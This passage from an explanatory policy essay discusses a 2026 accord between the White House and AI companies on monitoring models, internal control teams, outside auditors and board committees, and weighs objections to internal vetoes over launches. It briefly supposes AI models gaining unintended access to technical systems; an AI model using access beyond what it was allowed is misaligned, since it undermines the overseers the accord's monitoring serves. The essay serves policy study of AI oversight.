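On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that combines several of these ideas. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to technical systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked and that any faults were fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board would receive their reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

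That last clause goes further than most company policies because it makes directors responsible for fixing problems as well as hearing about them. It would also cover problems in training, where the SSC's authority is unclear. But the four layers don't penalize individuals or require the auditor's findings to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. At Meta, the committee may also lack independence, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

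The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it self-policing. The accord gives nobody the right to go to court over a missing audit, whereas an attorney general could do so if a state law required the audit. Its signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

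The companies have since set some dates. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. Some auditors may therefore start work before the companies agree on what auditors should test.

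OpenAI has linked its four assessor agreements to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements cover part of what an auditor would need to check, but OpenAI was still negotiating the broader assessment of its monitoring when it announced them. Anthropic's agreement with METR follows a proposal its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made before the accord. It is less clear what the other four signatories had done by early December beyond agreeing to the dates.

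### Objections to an internal veto

A company can abolish a veto it created. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause by amending its own policy, and OpenAI's directors reversed their dismissal of Altman within days. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who expects a chief executive to remove any internal team unless the company's basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance him.

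Supporters of binding power can reply that a company could make abolition slow or public, or require someone else's consent for it. OpenAI's nonprofit must already warn California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and a contract with a separate ethics board could require a long notice period. These measures would deter a quiet repeal but might not survive a crisis like the one in 2023. Caputo concedes that companies would still need outside regulation.

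A veto could also make employees less frank. If one doubtful test result can stop a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, a manager may ask for softer wording, or an engineer may not write down her doubts. The usual reply is to separate the power to halt a model from the power to punish people, much as the FAA does when it waives penalties for pilots. That removes the fear of discipline but not the resentment of colleagues. Regular audits would help because fewer halts would depend on one identifiable employee speaking up.

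The people with the veto may also know less than the people they overrule, so they could block a safe model because they misread a test, or approve a dangerous one because management explained it well. Schuett and colleagues accept that most ethics board members would lack the specific expertise to review a company's risk management, and that part-time members might also lack the time. They suggest choosing members with expertise and time in mind, or commissioning outside reviews. Under Caputo's design, specialists make the technical assessment and the board can act on it. Requiring better evidence from management also takes less expertise than designing a safeguard. Expertise does not guarantee a good decision either, as the handling of the June alert at OpenAI showed.
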